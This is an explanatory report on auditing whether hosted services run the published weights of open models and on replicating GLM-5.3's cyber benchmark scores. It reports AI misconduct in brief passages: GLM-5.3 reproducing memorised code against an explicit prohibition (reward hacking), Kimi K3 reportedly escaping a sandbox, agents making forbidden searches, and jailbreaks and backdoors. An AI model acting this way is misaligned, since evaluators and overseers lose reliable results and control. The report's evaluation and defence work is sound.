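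The same model can give different answers on different inference software. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compared five open-weight models on five inference programs and on Hugging Face's Transformers library, the reference. The weights, precision, prompts and hardware were fixed, and the temperature was zero. On school-level maths problems, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.5 per cent with Transformers and 61.9 per cent with Ollama, a program popular on personal computers. This was the widest gap in the main experiment, and three of the other four programs came within half a point of Transformers. In a repeat on another type of chip, the widest gap between programs was 17.2 points. An auditor who sees a low score should therefore check the software before concluding that the weights differ.

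Some variation remains even on one machine, because computers round as they calculate. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A busy server processes requests in groups, and the size of the group can change the order of such sums. A tiny difference may then change one token, and every later token depends on it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. Because of this nondeterminism, an auditor cannot simply demand identical text.

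### Fitting GLM-5.3 into 217 gigabytes

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. At 8 bits each, the 744 billion parameters in Z.ai's headline figure need 744 GB of memory. Hugging Face's count of 753 billion gives 753 GB, close to the size of the repository. A server also needs memory for the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the conversation so far.

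Few users have a machine that large, so many will choose a smaller copy. An article on *GLM-5.3* by the German site KIberblick lists the versions offered on release day by Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models. The smallest is 217 GB, or an average of about 2.3 bits per parameter on either parameter count. Its label, UD-IQ1_S, suggests one bit, so some weights must have kept considerably more. Eight bits can distinguish 256 values but two bits only four, so most weights in the small copy are rough approximations.

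Moderate quantization often lowers benchmark scores only slightly. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 8-bit copies on four benchmarks, and most scores barely changed. The largest fall was on competition maths problems, where Llama 3 8B dropped from 20.4 to 15.2 per cent, while Llama 3 70B stayed at 35.6 per cent. These results are weak evidence about the 217 GB copy of GLM-5.3, because Z.ai already stores nearly all of the original at 8 bits and the copy is about 70 per cent smaller than that original.

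Refusals need a separate test because a model can keep its maths score and still become easier to persuade to help with harmful tasks. Pape and colleagues found that one model's vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals) varied by 8.9 percentage points between inference programs. They didn't vary the precision in that test, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of quantization. But if changing the software can affect refusals that much, an auditor has no reason to assume that cutting the weights to 2.3 bits leaves refusals unchanged.

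The results of an audit of the original GLM-5.3 therefore may not apply to the small copy. The copy may refuse more or fewer requests, and it may solve fewer exploit tasks because small losses of reliability add up over many steps. A poor hacking score on the small copy would not be evidence that the original is safe. The results of a backdoor scan may not carry over either. Pape and colleagues cite studies in which attackers used numerical differences between platforms to activate backdoors.

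### Moonshot's vendor verifier

The simplest way to check a service is to give it the same tasks as the developer's own service and compare the results. According to Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, Moonshot built a tool for this because Kimi K2 performed inconsistently across providers and users had no easy way to check. It mainly checks tool calls, the structured commands that an agent sends to other software. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the tool replays Moonshot's prompts on a provider's service and checks whether the model's decisions to call a tool, and the contents of those calls, match Moonshot's results.

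Karvonen and colleagues report that some providers' tool-calling behaviour was only 61 to 72 per cent similar to the reference. This doesn't show that those providers had swapped the model. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, a developer describes trying to match Moonshot's results with the published weights. Moonshot's own service had made 1,286 tool calls in 4,000 requests without a formatting error. The same model running on vLLM, a widely used inference program, at first gave results that the developer called "broken".

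Moonshot released a broader version, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with Kimi K2.6. It first checks that the service enforces the right sampling settings, then tests the model on reading text in images, answering other visual questions, solving long maths problems, calling tools and programming. It includes the maths problems because long answers expose faults in quantization and the KV cache that short ones don't. Moonshot says it tested various providers and found a widespread gap between its own service and theirs.

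Moonshot sells access to Kimi in competition with these providers, so it has an interest in showing that they do worse. Others can repeat most of the tests, but not the programming one, which Moonshot did not publish. None of the verifier's checks measures refusals or hacking ability, which matter for a model with claimed cyber capabilities. Moonshot gives providers early access so they can test their systems. A developer that delays releasing its weights for safety reasons could do the same during the delay, to make sure that other companies will run the model correctly.

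### Comparing distributions of replies

A benchmark checks whether answers are right, so it can miss changes that alter the answers but leave them correct. Asking the model what it is doesn't help either. When Cai and colleagues asked models about their size or quantization, fewer than 5 per cent of the answers were reliable. They also trained classifiers to distinguish an original model's text from that of its 8-bit copy, and the classifiers did no better than chance.

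*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for whether a service runs the published model. The auditor sends 25 prompts to the service about ten times each, and does the same with a trusted copy of the model. The test counts matches, which are positions where two replies to the same prompt have the same token. If *A* is the average number of matches between two replies from the trusted copy, *B* the average between two replies from the service, and *C* the average between one reply from each, the distance between the two sources is *A* + *B* − 2*C*.

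If both sources run the same model, all three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. If replies from the same source match in 20 places on average, and replies from different sources in 15, the distance is 20 + 20 − 30 = 10. To test whether chance could explain this, the auditor pools the replies, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the distance, repeating this hundreds of times. If the original distance is larger than 95 per cent of the recalculated ones, that counts as evidence that the sources differ.

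The test's median power, or probability of flagging a service that differs from the published model, was 77.4 per cent in simulations with quantized and watermarked models. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 services from nine companies that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and flagged 11. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the replies. Some services were further from the published weights than a different model would have been.

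The method is much weaker against a provider that mixes models. Cai and colleagues tested it on services that sent different shares of their requests to an 8-bit copy. When the copy handled 20 per cent of requests, the test flagged the service no more often than it would have flagged an honest one. For smaller models, the test detected the copy less than 20 per cent of the time even when every reply came from it.

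### Comparing token probabilities

Token probabilities contain more information than text, because two copies may produce the same word but assign it slightly different probabilities. If the service reports these probabilities, the auditor can run the same text through a trusted copy and compare the numbers. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software method, sensitive enough to reveal quantization, but they do not give a detection rate. Even with the right weights, the numbers varied somewhat between inference programs and types of chip.

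The provider also has to supply the probabilities. In March 2025, four of the 11 providers that Cai and colleagues surveyed gave none, and the others gave them for at most 20 candidate tokens at each position. A dishonest provider could stop supplying them, or return genuine ones only when it suspected an audit. Users of finished products may see even less. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) covers services where the only evidence is a summary of the model's reasoning.

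### Replaying the random choices

DiFR, a method from Karvonen and colleagues, allows for numerical noise by removing most of the other randomness. Inference programs commonly pick a token by adding a random number to the model's score for each candidate and choosing the one with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, a starting value that always produces the same sequence, so an auditor who knows the seed can recreate them.

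The auditor feeds the prompt and the provider's reply into a trusted copy, adds the same random numbers and finds the token with the highest total at each position. The score for that position is the highest total minus the total of the token that the provider returned, so it is zero when the two tokens match. More than 98 per cent of tokens normally match. Rounding differences produce a few small scores, whereas wrong weights or settings produce more and larger ones. The auditor averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with averages from known honest set-ups.

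With 300 tokens, roughly 200 words, DiFR separated 4-bit copies from unaltered ones almost perfectly. A subtler change, storing the KV cache at 8 bits, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. An auditor without the seed can instead use the average probability that the trusted copy assigns to the provider's tokens, but detecting quantization this way takes about five to ten times as much text. A provider can also defeat this test by adjusting the temperature until the average matches what the auditor expects. The largest model in these tests had 30 billion parameters, about 4 per cent of GLM-5.3's count.

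At temperature zero the software makes no random choices, so no seed is needed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to check five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. Groq's replies were close to those of the original weights, and Silicon Flow's matched the 8-bit copy it advertised. The other three companies' replies diverged more. Two of them, Cerebras and DeepInfra, were using an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference. A failed test is therefore a reason to ask the provider about its settings before accusing it of fraud.

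The provider could also send a compressed record of the model's internal calculations with each reply. Karvonen and colleagues used this method to detect 4-bit copies from two tokens. The record shows that somebody ran the right model on the text, but not that that model wrote the text.

### Detecting occasional substitution

A provider that wants to save money without being noticed might send only one request in ten to a cheaper model. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a test for this case that needs one ordinary text reply per prompt.

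The method measures each reply's surprisal, or how improbable the reply is under a trusted copy of the advertised model. If *S* is the reply's total surprisal minus the total expected for text generated by the copy, and *V* is the variance of that total, the reply's score is *z* = *S*/√*V*. Honest differences in settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first finds the temperature that brings the average score closest to zero. Replies from another model still have unusually high scores after this adjustment. The auditor counts the replies with *z* above 3 and flags the service if there are more than honest settings would produce, which in the main experiments meant more than five to eight in 200.

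Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 services that they judged honest from the providers' documentation and a short test. The highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 per cent. They then simulated dishonest services by mixing in real replies from other models. With 10 per cent substitution and 200 requests, the method detected the dishonest service at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. When they calibrated two older tests, including the one by Gao and colleagues, to tolerate the same honest settings, neither detected any dishonest services.

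The remaining set-ups show where the method fails. The hardest substitute to detect was Qwen3.6-27B, served in place of its successor, Qwen3.8-27B. In one version of that test, which used long replies from the developer's own platform, the detection rate never exceeded 7 per cent, even when a quarter of the replies came from the older model. The same problem could arise with GLM-5.3, which shares a base model with GLM-5.2 but is much better at writing exploits. If the two also write alike, a provider that served GLM-5.2 as GLM-5.3 might well pass the check.

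The test also does not reliably detect quantization. Services running 4-bit copies of the Qwen model passed nearly every time. An auditor checking for both problems needs DiFR or token probabilities for the first and something like API-TAIL for the second.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Vendor Verifier | Replies and tool calls, and the developer's reference results | About 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers |
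| Model equality testing | Repeated replies to each prompt, and a trusted copy | Under $1 in service charges per audit |
| Token-probability comparison | Probabilities from the provider, and a trusted copy | One local pass over each reply |
| DiFR | Replies, the seed and sampling code (no seed at temperature zero), and a trusted copy | One local pass over each reply |
| API-TAIL | One reply per prompt, and a trusted copy | Under $0.16 in service charges and 2 to 8 minutes on one GPU |

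Except for the verifier's, these figures come from models much smaller than GLM-5.3. To audit a GLM-5.3 service with any method that needs a trusted copy, the auditor has to run the full 8-bit model, which takes a server with more than 750 GB of memory for the model alone. The 217 GB copy would not work as the reference, because the audit is meant to check that the service runs the full model.

### How many requests to check

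Suppose a provider sends 5 per cent of requests to a different model, and the auditor can recognise every substituted reply. If the auditor sends 60 random requests, the chance that they all go to the published model is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6 per cent, so the auditor has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one substitution. If the provider substitutes only 1 per cent of requests, that chance falls to about 45 per cent.

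Real tests miss some substitutions. If the provider answers a share *s* of requests with a substitute model and the auditor recognises a share *d* of those substitutions, the chance of catching at least one in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *sd*)ⁿ. If *s* is 5 per cent and *d* is 50 per cent, an auditor who sends 60 requests has a 78 per cent chance of catching one, and needs 119 requests for a 95 per cent chance.

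False alarms are a bigger obstacle. If the test wrongly flags 1 per cent of genuine replies, an honest provider has a 45 per cent chance of at least one flag in 60 requests. The auditor therefore can't treat a single flagged reply as proof and has to count them, as Mei and colleagues do. At 5 per cent substitution, 200 requests contain about ten substituted replies, and most of these have to be flagged before the count passes the threshold. The median detection rate at that level was about 55 per cent across the 16 set-ups, compared with more than 99.9 per cent in the simple calculation, which assumes perfect recognition.

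The formula also holds only if the provider treats the auditor like any other customer. A provider might handle half its traffic in the six busiest hours of the day and send 10 per cent of those requests to a substitute model, but none at other times. The overall substitution rate would be 5 per cent, but an audit outside those hours would find nothing, however many requests it made. A provider could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send them to the genuine model, or use the genuine model only at temperature zero, where anyone can reproduce the replies. Auditors can make such evasion harder by using ordinary prompts and settings, spreading requests over several weeks and sending them from different customers' accounts.

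A provider that wants to prove its honesty can run the model on trusted hardware, meaning chips with a protected area that produces a signed statement of the code and weights loaded there. Cai and colleagues measured how this affected the output of Llama 3 8B on one such chip. Output fell by about 15 per cent with a single request at a time, but by less than 3 per cent with 64 at once, which is closer to a commercial service. The provider would have to adopt the system, and users would have to trust the chip maker. Users would also need a reliable hash of the genuine weights to compare with the statement, which Z.ai could supply by signing the files for GLM-5.3.

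## Reproducing the published cyber results

Once Z.ai had published GLM-5.3's weights, anyone with a large enough server could rerun its cyber tests without access from Z.ai. Several groups have since tested the model's hacking ability, but none appears to have repeated Z.ai's headline result, 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, under the same conditions. Those conditions matter because changing the software or budget can move a score by more than the gaps between the leading models.

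### Setting up the test

A replicator first downloads one revision of the weights and records their hashes, then checks that the server runs the model properly. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good guide to checking the server. CAISI ran the downloaded model on its own cloud servers with the settings Z.ai recommends. It chose an 8-bit copy because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to users. To rule out faults in the set-up, it repeated two of Z.ai's published results, one on science questions and one on competition maths. On CAISI's other maths tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without a prompt that Z.ai supplies.

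In the model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai lists the settings for its cyber tests, including maximum reasoning effort, a temperature of 1.0 and up to 128,000 new tokens per reply. Z.ai used version 2.1.207 of Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line programming tool, as the harness, with its web tools switched off, and placed the agent inside the container that holds the target program.

The replicator then needs the same tasks. CyberGym has 1,507, and Wang and colleagues spent roughly $3,000 to run one leading model on all of them without extended reasoning. They also offer a random subset of 300 tasks. A score of 84.5 per cent on the subset would have a margin of error of about four points either way, which is enough to expose a badly inflated claim but not to rank similar models. For ExploitGym, Z.ai used 869 of the 898 tasks and does not identify the other 29 in the card. Even if GLM-5.3 had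 failed all 29, its six-hour success rate would have fallen only from 15.0 to 14.5 per cent.

The time limits are harder to match. Z.ai set none for CyberGym, but for ExploitGym it adjusted each model's thinking time to a standard speed of 115 tokens per second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. At 115 tokens per second, GLM-5.3 would generate about 828,000 tokens in two hours, so someone replicating the test on a server that produces 50 tokens per second would have to let it generate text for 4.6 hours.

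This adjustment also favours fast models. Kimi K3 can produce only about 288,000 tokens in two hours. It needs six hours to produce 864,000, which is slightly more than GLM-5.3's two-hour allowance. When both models had two hours, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and K3 solved 36. When both could produce roughly the same number of tokens, GLM-5.3 solved 105 and K3 solved 70. Speed helps a real attacker, but about half of GLM-5.3's lead under the two-hour limit came from speed rather than skill per token.

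The replicator should run the agents on machines that cannot reach anything valuable, and should not assume that a sandbox will contain them, because Kimi K3 reportedly escaped from one. Z.ai removed the programs' Git data, which can include later fixes, and blocked all websites except a few that the agent needed to install tools. One of the permitted sites, deb.debian.org, also distributes source code for newer versions of many programs. An agent could in principle download a fixed version and compare it with the flawed one, so the replicator should log every download and check for this.

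Z.ai ran CyberGym once. At a temperature of 1.0, the model would solve a somewhat different set of tasks in a second run, and several runs would show how many results change. The replicator should report both the average success rate per attempt and the number of tasks solved at least once. A model that solves a task in one attempt out of five on average has a 67 per cent chance of solving it at least once in five attempts.

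### Leaked answers and broken rules

A correct answer is weak evidence of skill if the agent looked it up. Tencent (2026) faced this problem when it used CyberGym to test Xuanwu Atuin AI, a system in which a manager agent directs several others. Tencent told the agents not to search for known vulnerabilities but did not block the internet. Other AI models then reviewed the tool calls in every successful run, and Tencent discarded and repeated 127 that had broken the rule. Staff checked 50 of the runs that had passed review and found no further violations. If those 50 were a random sample, as many as 6 per cent of the successful runs could still have included a forbidden search.

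Tencent also had to correct its first score of 85.1 per cent. After talking to CyberGym's developers, it found that the agents had received feedback from the server that checks answers against the fixed program. Tencent replaced the feedback with an internal reviewer, and the score fell to 84.0 per cent.

A model without internet access can still use code it remembers from training. Irregular, an AI security firm, planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code it reconstructed from memory. A model that remembers the original code can look for the lines that differ. In some of these runs, the model used its memory only to support something it had already found, so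 the 80 per cent figure doesn't show that most of them would have failed without it.

The model broke no rule in that test. In a separate test, Irregular explicitly prohibited the model from reproducing memorised code, but it repeatedly did so and reached correct answers. Irregular called this reward hacking, which means getting the expected result by bypassing a constraint that matters to the test. Anyone reproducing the results therefore needs to read the transcripts as well as count the correct answers.

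CyberGym's tasks are also old enough that they may be in models' training data. Wang and colleagues checked whether four models did better on flaws disclosed before their training data ended than on later ones, and found no statistically significant difference. GPT-4.1 solved 9.7 per cent of the earlier tasks and 5.6 per cent of the later ones, but with only 142 later tasks, the check could easily have missed a moderate effect. It may be impossible to repeat the check on the newest models, because every flaw in the benchmark was public by 21 April 2025.

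Fresh tasks avoid this problem, and Shi and colleagues automated much of CyberGym-E2E's construction so that they could add future vulnerabilities. Private tasks also help. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that it could not have been trained on.

### Publishing the logs

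A replicator should publish the result of every run on every task, along with the model revision, the settings and the number of tokens used. CyberGym includes only flaws that maintainers had patched at least three months earlier, so inputs that trigger them are fairly safe to share.

The full logs may contain more dangerous material. In the original CyberGym experiments, Wang and colleagues found 759 inputs that crashed patched versions of programs. Of these, 35 also crashed the latest versions, which led the team to nine previously unknown vulnerabilities. A replicator should run every crashing input against current software before publishing it, and report any new flaws privately. For exploit tests, it can publish which steps the agent completed and withhold the working attack. It could also publish a hash of the complete transcripts and let vetted reviewers read them to check for cheating.

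### What publication makes testable

| Z.ai's claim | Can outsiders test it? | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3's CyberGym score | Yes | Z.ai's result for each task |
| GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score | Yes | Results of the three separate attempts |
| GLM-5.3's ExploitGym score | Mostly | The list of 869 tasks |
| Scores for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Only through hosted services | The weights, and control over safeguards |
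| A 50 per cent improvement on Z.ai Code Bench | No | The tasks, which Z.ai keeps in-house |
| 2,436 vulnerabilities found | Only those already public | Details under embargo |
| Every gain came from post-training | No | Training records and intermediate checkpoints |

When an embargo ends, outsiders can check whether the flaw is real. Without transcripts of the search, they still cannot tell how much of the work a model did.

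Outsiders also can't repeat tests that government institutes keep private. Secrecy stops developers from training on the tasks, but it means readers have to trust the institute's scoring. They have more reason to trust it when two institutes with different tests reach similar conclusions.

### 84.5 per cent against 83.8

Z.ai's lead over Anthropic on CyberGym is 0.7 percentage points, or about ten tasks. The 83.8 per cent is Claude Fable 5's score, not Mythos 5's. The card for *GLM-5.3* has "w/ fallback" beside the name, which suggests that another model took over when Fable 5's safeguards stopped a request, though Z.ai does not explain the term.

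The standard error of a score measures how much it would typically vary if the testers had drawn a different set of similar tasks. For a success rate *p* on *n* independent tasks, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.845 and *n* = 1,507, this gives 0.93 percentage points, so a 95 per cent confidence interval for GLM-5.3's score runs from about 82.7 to 86.3 per cent.

Fable 5's score has a standard error of 0.95 points. If the two results are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.93² + 0.95²), or 1.33 points. The 95 per cent interval for GLM-5.3's lead over Fable 5 runs from −1.9 to 3.3 points, which includes zero. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 83.6 per cent, and DeepSeek V4-Pro-0813, at 83.3, are also too close to GLM-5.3 to rank above or below it. GLM-5.3's 7.3-point gain over GLM-5.2 is about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

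Wang and colleagues removed duplicates, but the tasks are still not fully independent. The 1,507 flaws come from only 188 projects, and ten of those supply more than a third of the flaws. A model that understands one video format, for example, may solve several tasks in the same program. If every project had eight tasks and results within a project had a correlation of 0.1, the variance of GLM-5.3's score would be 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7 times as large, and its standard error would rise to about 1.2 points. The uneven spread of tasks across projects would probably raise it further.

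Per-task results would allow a more sensitive comparison. Tasks that both models solve or both fail do not help to rank them, so an analyst looks only at the tasks where they differ. Suppose GLM-5.3 solves 15 tasks that Fable 5 fails, and Fable 5 solves five that GLM-5.3 fails. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4 per cent of the time. If the split were 105 to 95, the lead would still be ten tasks, but equally good models would produce a lead at least that large about half the time.

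Paired results would not settle the comparison if the two models ran under different conditions. Z.ai describes its CyberGym set-up only for GLM-5.3, so Fable 5's score may come from a different harness.

### One model, several harnesses

Wang and colleagues compared four harnesses, all running GPT-4.1 with the same average budget of about $2 per task. Two were general programming agents and two were built for capture-the-flag challenges. All four had similar success rates, but they often solved different tasks. Combined, they solved 18.4 per cent of the tasks, nearly twice the best individual result. Some of that increase would have come from running a single harness four times, because the model's choices are partly random.

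More elaborate systems seem to make a bigger difference. Tencent's agents follow written procedures based on how experts work, use a debugger and review one another's findings. Tencent repeated its test with GLM-5.2 in *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* (2026), and the table compares its CyberGym scores with Z.ai's.

| Model | Z.ai's reported score | Score in Tencent's system |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 68.7% | 84.0% |
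| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 84.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | Not reported |

Tencent credits the 15.3-point gap for GLM-5.1 to the design of its system. This comparison is less controlled than the one with GPT-4.1, because Tencent allowed internet access and may have let its agents do much more work on each task. But the gap is more than 20 times GLM-5.3's lead over Fable 5.

Tencent published its GLM-5.2 result on 17 July, four weeks before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. So a model that people could already download had matched GLM-5.3's headline score, which is one more reason to judge the release by its exploit scores instead. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should also test earlier open models in the strongest harness it can find, because attackers can choose their own harness.

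Scoring rules can also affect results. On ExploitBench, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 per cent (standard error 0.9), while Z.ai lists 24.4 per cent. Z.ai may have combined three attempts at each flaw for GLM-5.2, as it did for GLM-5.3. If one attempt achieves steps 1, 2 and 3 and another achieves steps 1, 2 and 4, the combined result is four steps, but the average is three.

The ExploitBench scores that UK AISI and CAISI later gave GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match the figures on Z.ai's card after rounding. The match may not be independent confirmation, because Z.ai describes running only GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench and could have taken the other scores from the institutes.

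### How far open models trail on hacking

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. It measures the lag between the release of a closed model and the release of an open model that matches it. AISI put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025.

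The first set of tests contained 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, web attacks and cryptography. Eighteen were suitable for a technical person without security training, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and eight for an expert. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four levels, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months before it.

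Both open models did worse on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack. Over ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not among the best models at hacking even then. DeepSeek's lag on this test was probably longer than seven months, so the institute's headline range fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro.

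AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

The open models were much cheaper to run. The table gives average costs at the developers' advertised prices, counting only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

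| Open model | Cost per task | Closed model it matched | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | $6.12 | Opus 4.6 | $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 | Opus 4.5 | $12.50 |

The institute used other hosting companies for the open models, so actual costs may differ. An attacker who can easily check whether an attempt worked could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5. But these prices come from tasks that are easy for both models, and extra attempts may not help with a step that the cheaper model cannot do at all.

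The institute did little to tune the open models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It warns that the shorter lag does not predict how soon open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made some of the largest jumps the institute has recorded. CAISI independently found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to Opus 4.6's, which supports the four-month end of the range.

### SaferAI's results and what counts as a refusal

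SaferAI, a safety non-profit, also tested GLM-5.2 and placed it a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks. Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark with it.

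In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests, each written to state a harmful or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI used known jailbreaks. But it never refused when given ten exploit-writing tasks from ExploitBench that had no openly malicious framing. An attacker can usually leave out the malicious purpose, so the exploit tasks better indicate how much refusals would hinder an attack.

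Refusals also complicate comparisons of ability. If a closed model declines half of a benchmark, its score partly reflects its safeguards. CAISI avoided much of this problem by testing the American models' abilities with system-level safeguards off and testing refusals separately with the safeguards on. SaferAI's experience with Opus 4.7 suggests that evaluators who can't test with safeguards off may be unable to measure a closed model's abilities at all.

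### Independent tests of GLM-5.3

Irregular tested the published weights of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, in which the model had to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. It refused none of the attacks and completed three of them at least once each. In those three, according to Help Net Security, it used a compromised application to reach internal services, coordinated several machines and repaired its own scripts.

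This was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the previous model did best on short technical tasks. Leading closed models did far better than GLM-5.3 in separate tests. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* also reports that a closed model scored 12 out of 12. The scenarios were not identical, but that alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

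Anthropic found a much smaller gap in September. The Straits Times reported that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of Anthropic's attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos. Z.ai itself reported a larger gap on ExploitGym with the two-hour limit, where GLM-5.3 solved 12 per cent of the tasks and Fable 5 solved about 21 per cent. The matching 12 per cent may be a coincidence, since Anthropic may have used different tasks and budgets. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has warned about the dangers of open weights, so another group should repeat its test before anyone relies on the two-point gap.

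The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind leading American systems. In April 2026, four months before GLM-5.3 was announced, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made the jumps that AISI had said open models might not soon repeat. Z.ai's ExploitBench score of 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3 fits this estimate, falling between the 40.7 per cent that CAISI measured for GPT-5.5 and the 57.2 per cent it measured for Mythos Preview, although Z.ai's way of combining attempts probably raises its figure somewhat.

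These results support Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.3 is much better at exploiting software than earlier open models, but not the impression from CyberGym that it has caught up with the best closed models, especially in long attacks across a network.

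## Safeguards and duties when users run the model themselves

Irregular ran its attacks on the published weights of GLM-5.3, so Z.ai could not screen the requests or close the testers' account. Z.ai also lacks this control over anyone else who self-hosts the model. A criminal can run it without any of the safeguards of a hosted service, though a hospital checking its own software can keep or rebuild most of them.

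### What happens to each safeguard

The table compares two kinds of operator, meaning whoever runs the downloaded model.

| Safeguard | An operator who wants it | An operator who wants it gone |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Gets it with the weights, but may weaken it by accident | Can train it away, or download a copy that someone else has altered |
| Input and output classifiers | Has to install and maintain them | Leaves them out |
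| Account checks | Can check its own staff or customers | Checks nobody |
| Usage monitoring | Can log activity on its own machines | Keeps no logs |
| Bans | Can shut out its own users | Has no account for the developer to close |
| Corrections after release | Has to notice and install them | Keeps the old version |

Refusal training is the only safeguard in the weights themselves, and an operator can lose it unintentionally. Casper and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning with no harmful purpose still made models more likely to cause harm. A company that trains GLM-5.3 on its own code should therefore retest the model's refusals afterwards. It should also retest them after switching to a quantized copy. Someone who wants the refusals gone may not need to train anything, because people have already published thousands of open-weight text models with their safeguards deliberately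 disabled. CAISI notes that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards no matter how well it resists jailbreak prompts.

Account checks, monitoring and bans depend on the provider knowing its users, but a developer may not know who has a model once it is published. The Hugging Face record for *GLM-5.3* lists 442,064 downloads, though the number of people is probably much smaller because automated systems often download the same files repeatedly. Z.ai required no access request, so it has no list of their names. Requiring one would have identified the first recipients, but not anyone they passed the files to.

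Closed models have weak safeguards too. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that work on many kinds of harmful request) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The developer of a closed model can respond by changing the version that everyone uses, while a developer of open weights can only publish a correction and hope that people install it. Most operators will want a correction that stops an agent from leaking passwords, but people seeking to misuse the model will keep the old version if the correction adds refusals.

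### Building protection into the weights

Everyone who downloads a model gets its weights, so researchers have tried to build protections into the weights that are harder to remove. Casper and colleagues expect that enough fine-tuning can undo any such protection, so the realistic aim is to make removal expensive. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) report that methods for training a finished model to resist tampering have generally held up poorly beyond a few dozen steps of hostile training. Developers can instead filter the pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns, so that the model never acquires the dangerous knowledge.

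O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, removing text about biological threats from the data for some of them. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, though Casper and colleagues point out that it also discarded many harmless documents. O'Brien's team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as the existing safeguards the team compared. The team saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

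This is a large improvement, but the attack still took little computation. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token, so 300 million tokens on a model of this size require about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ per second would finish in about nine hours. An attacker may well find it harder to collect 300 million tokens of specialist text. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information from the prompt or a search tool, which limits the protection when a model works as an agent.

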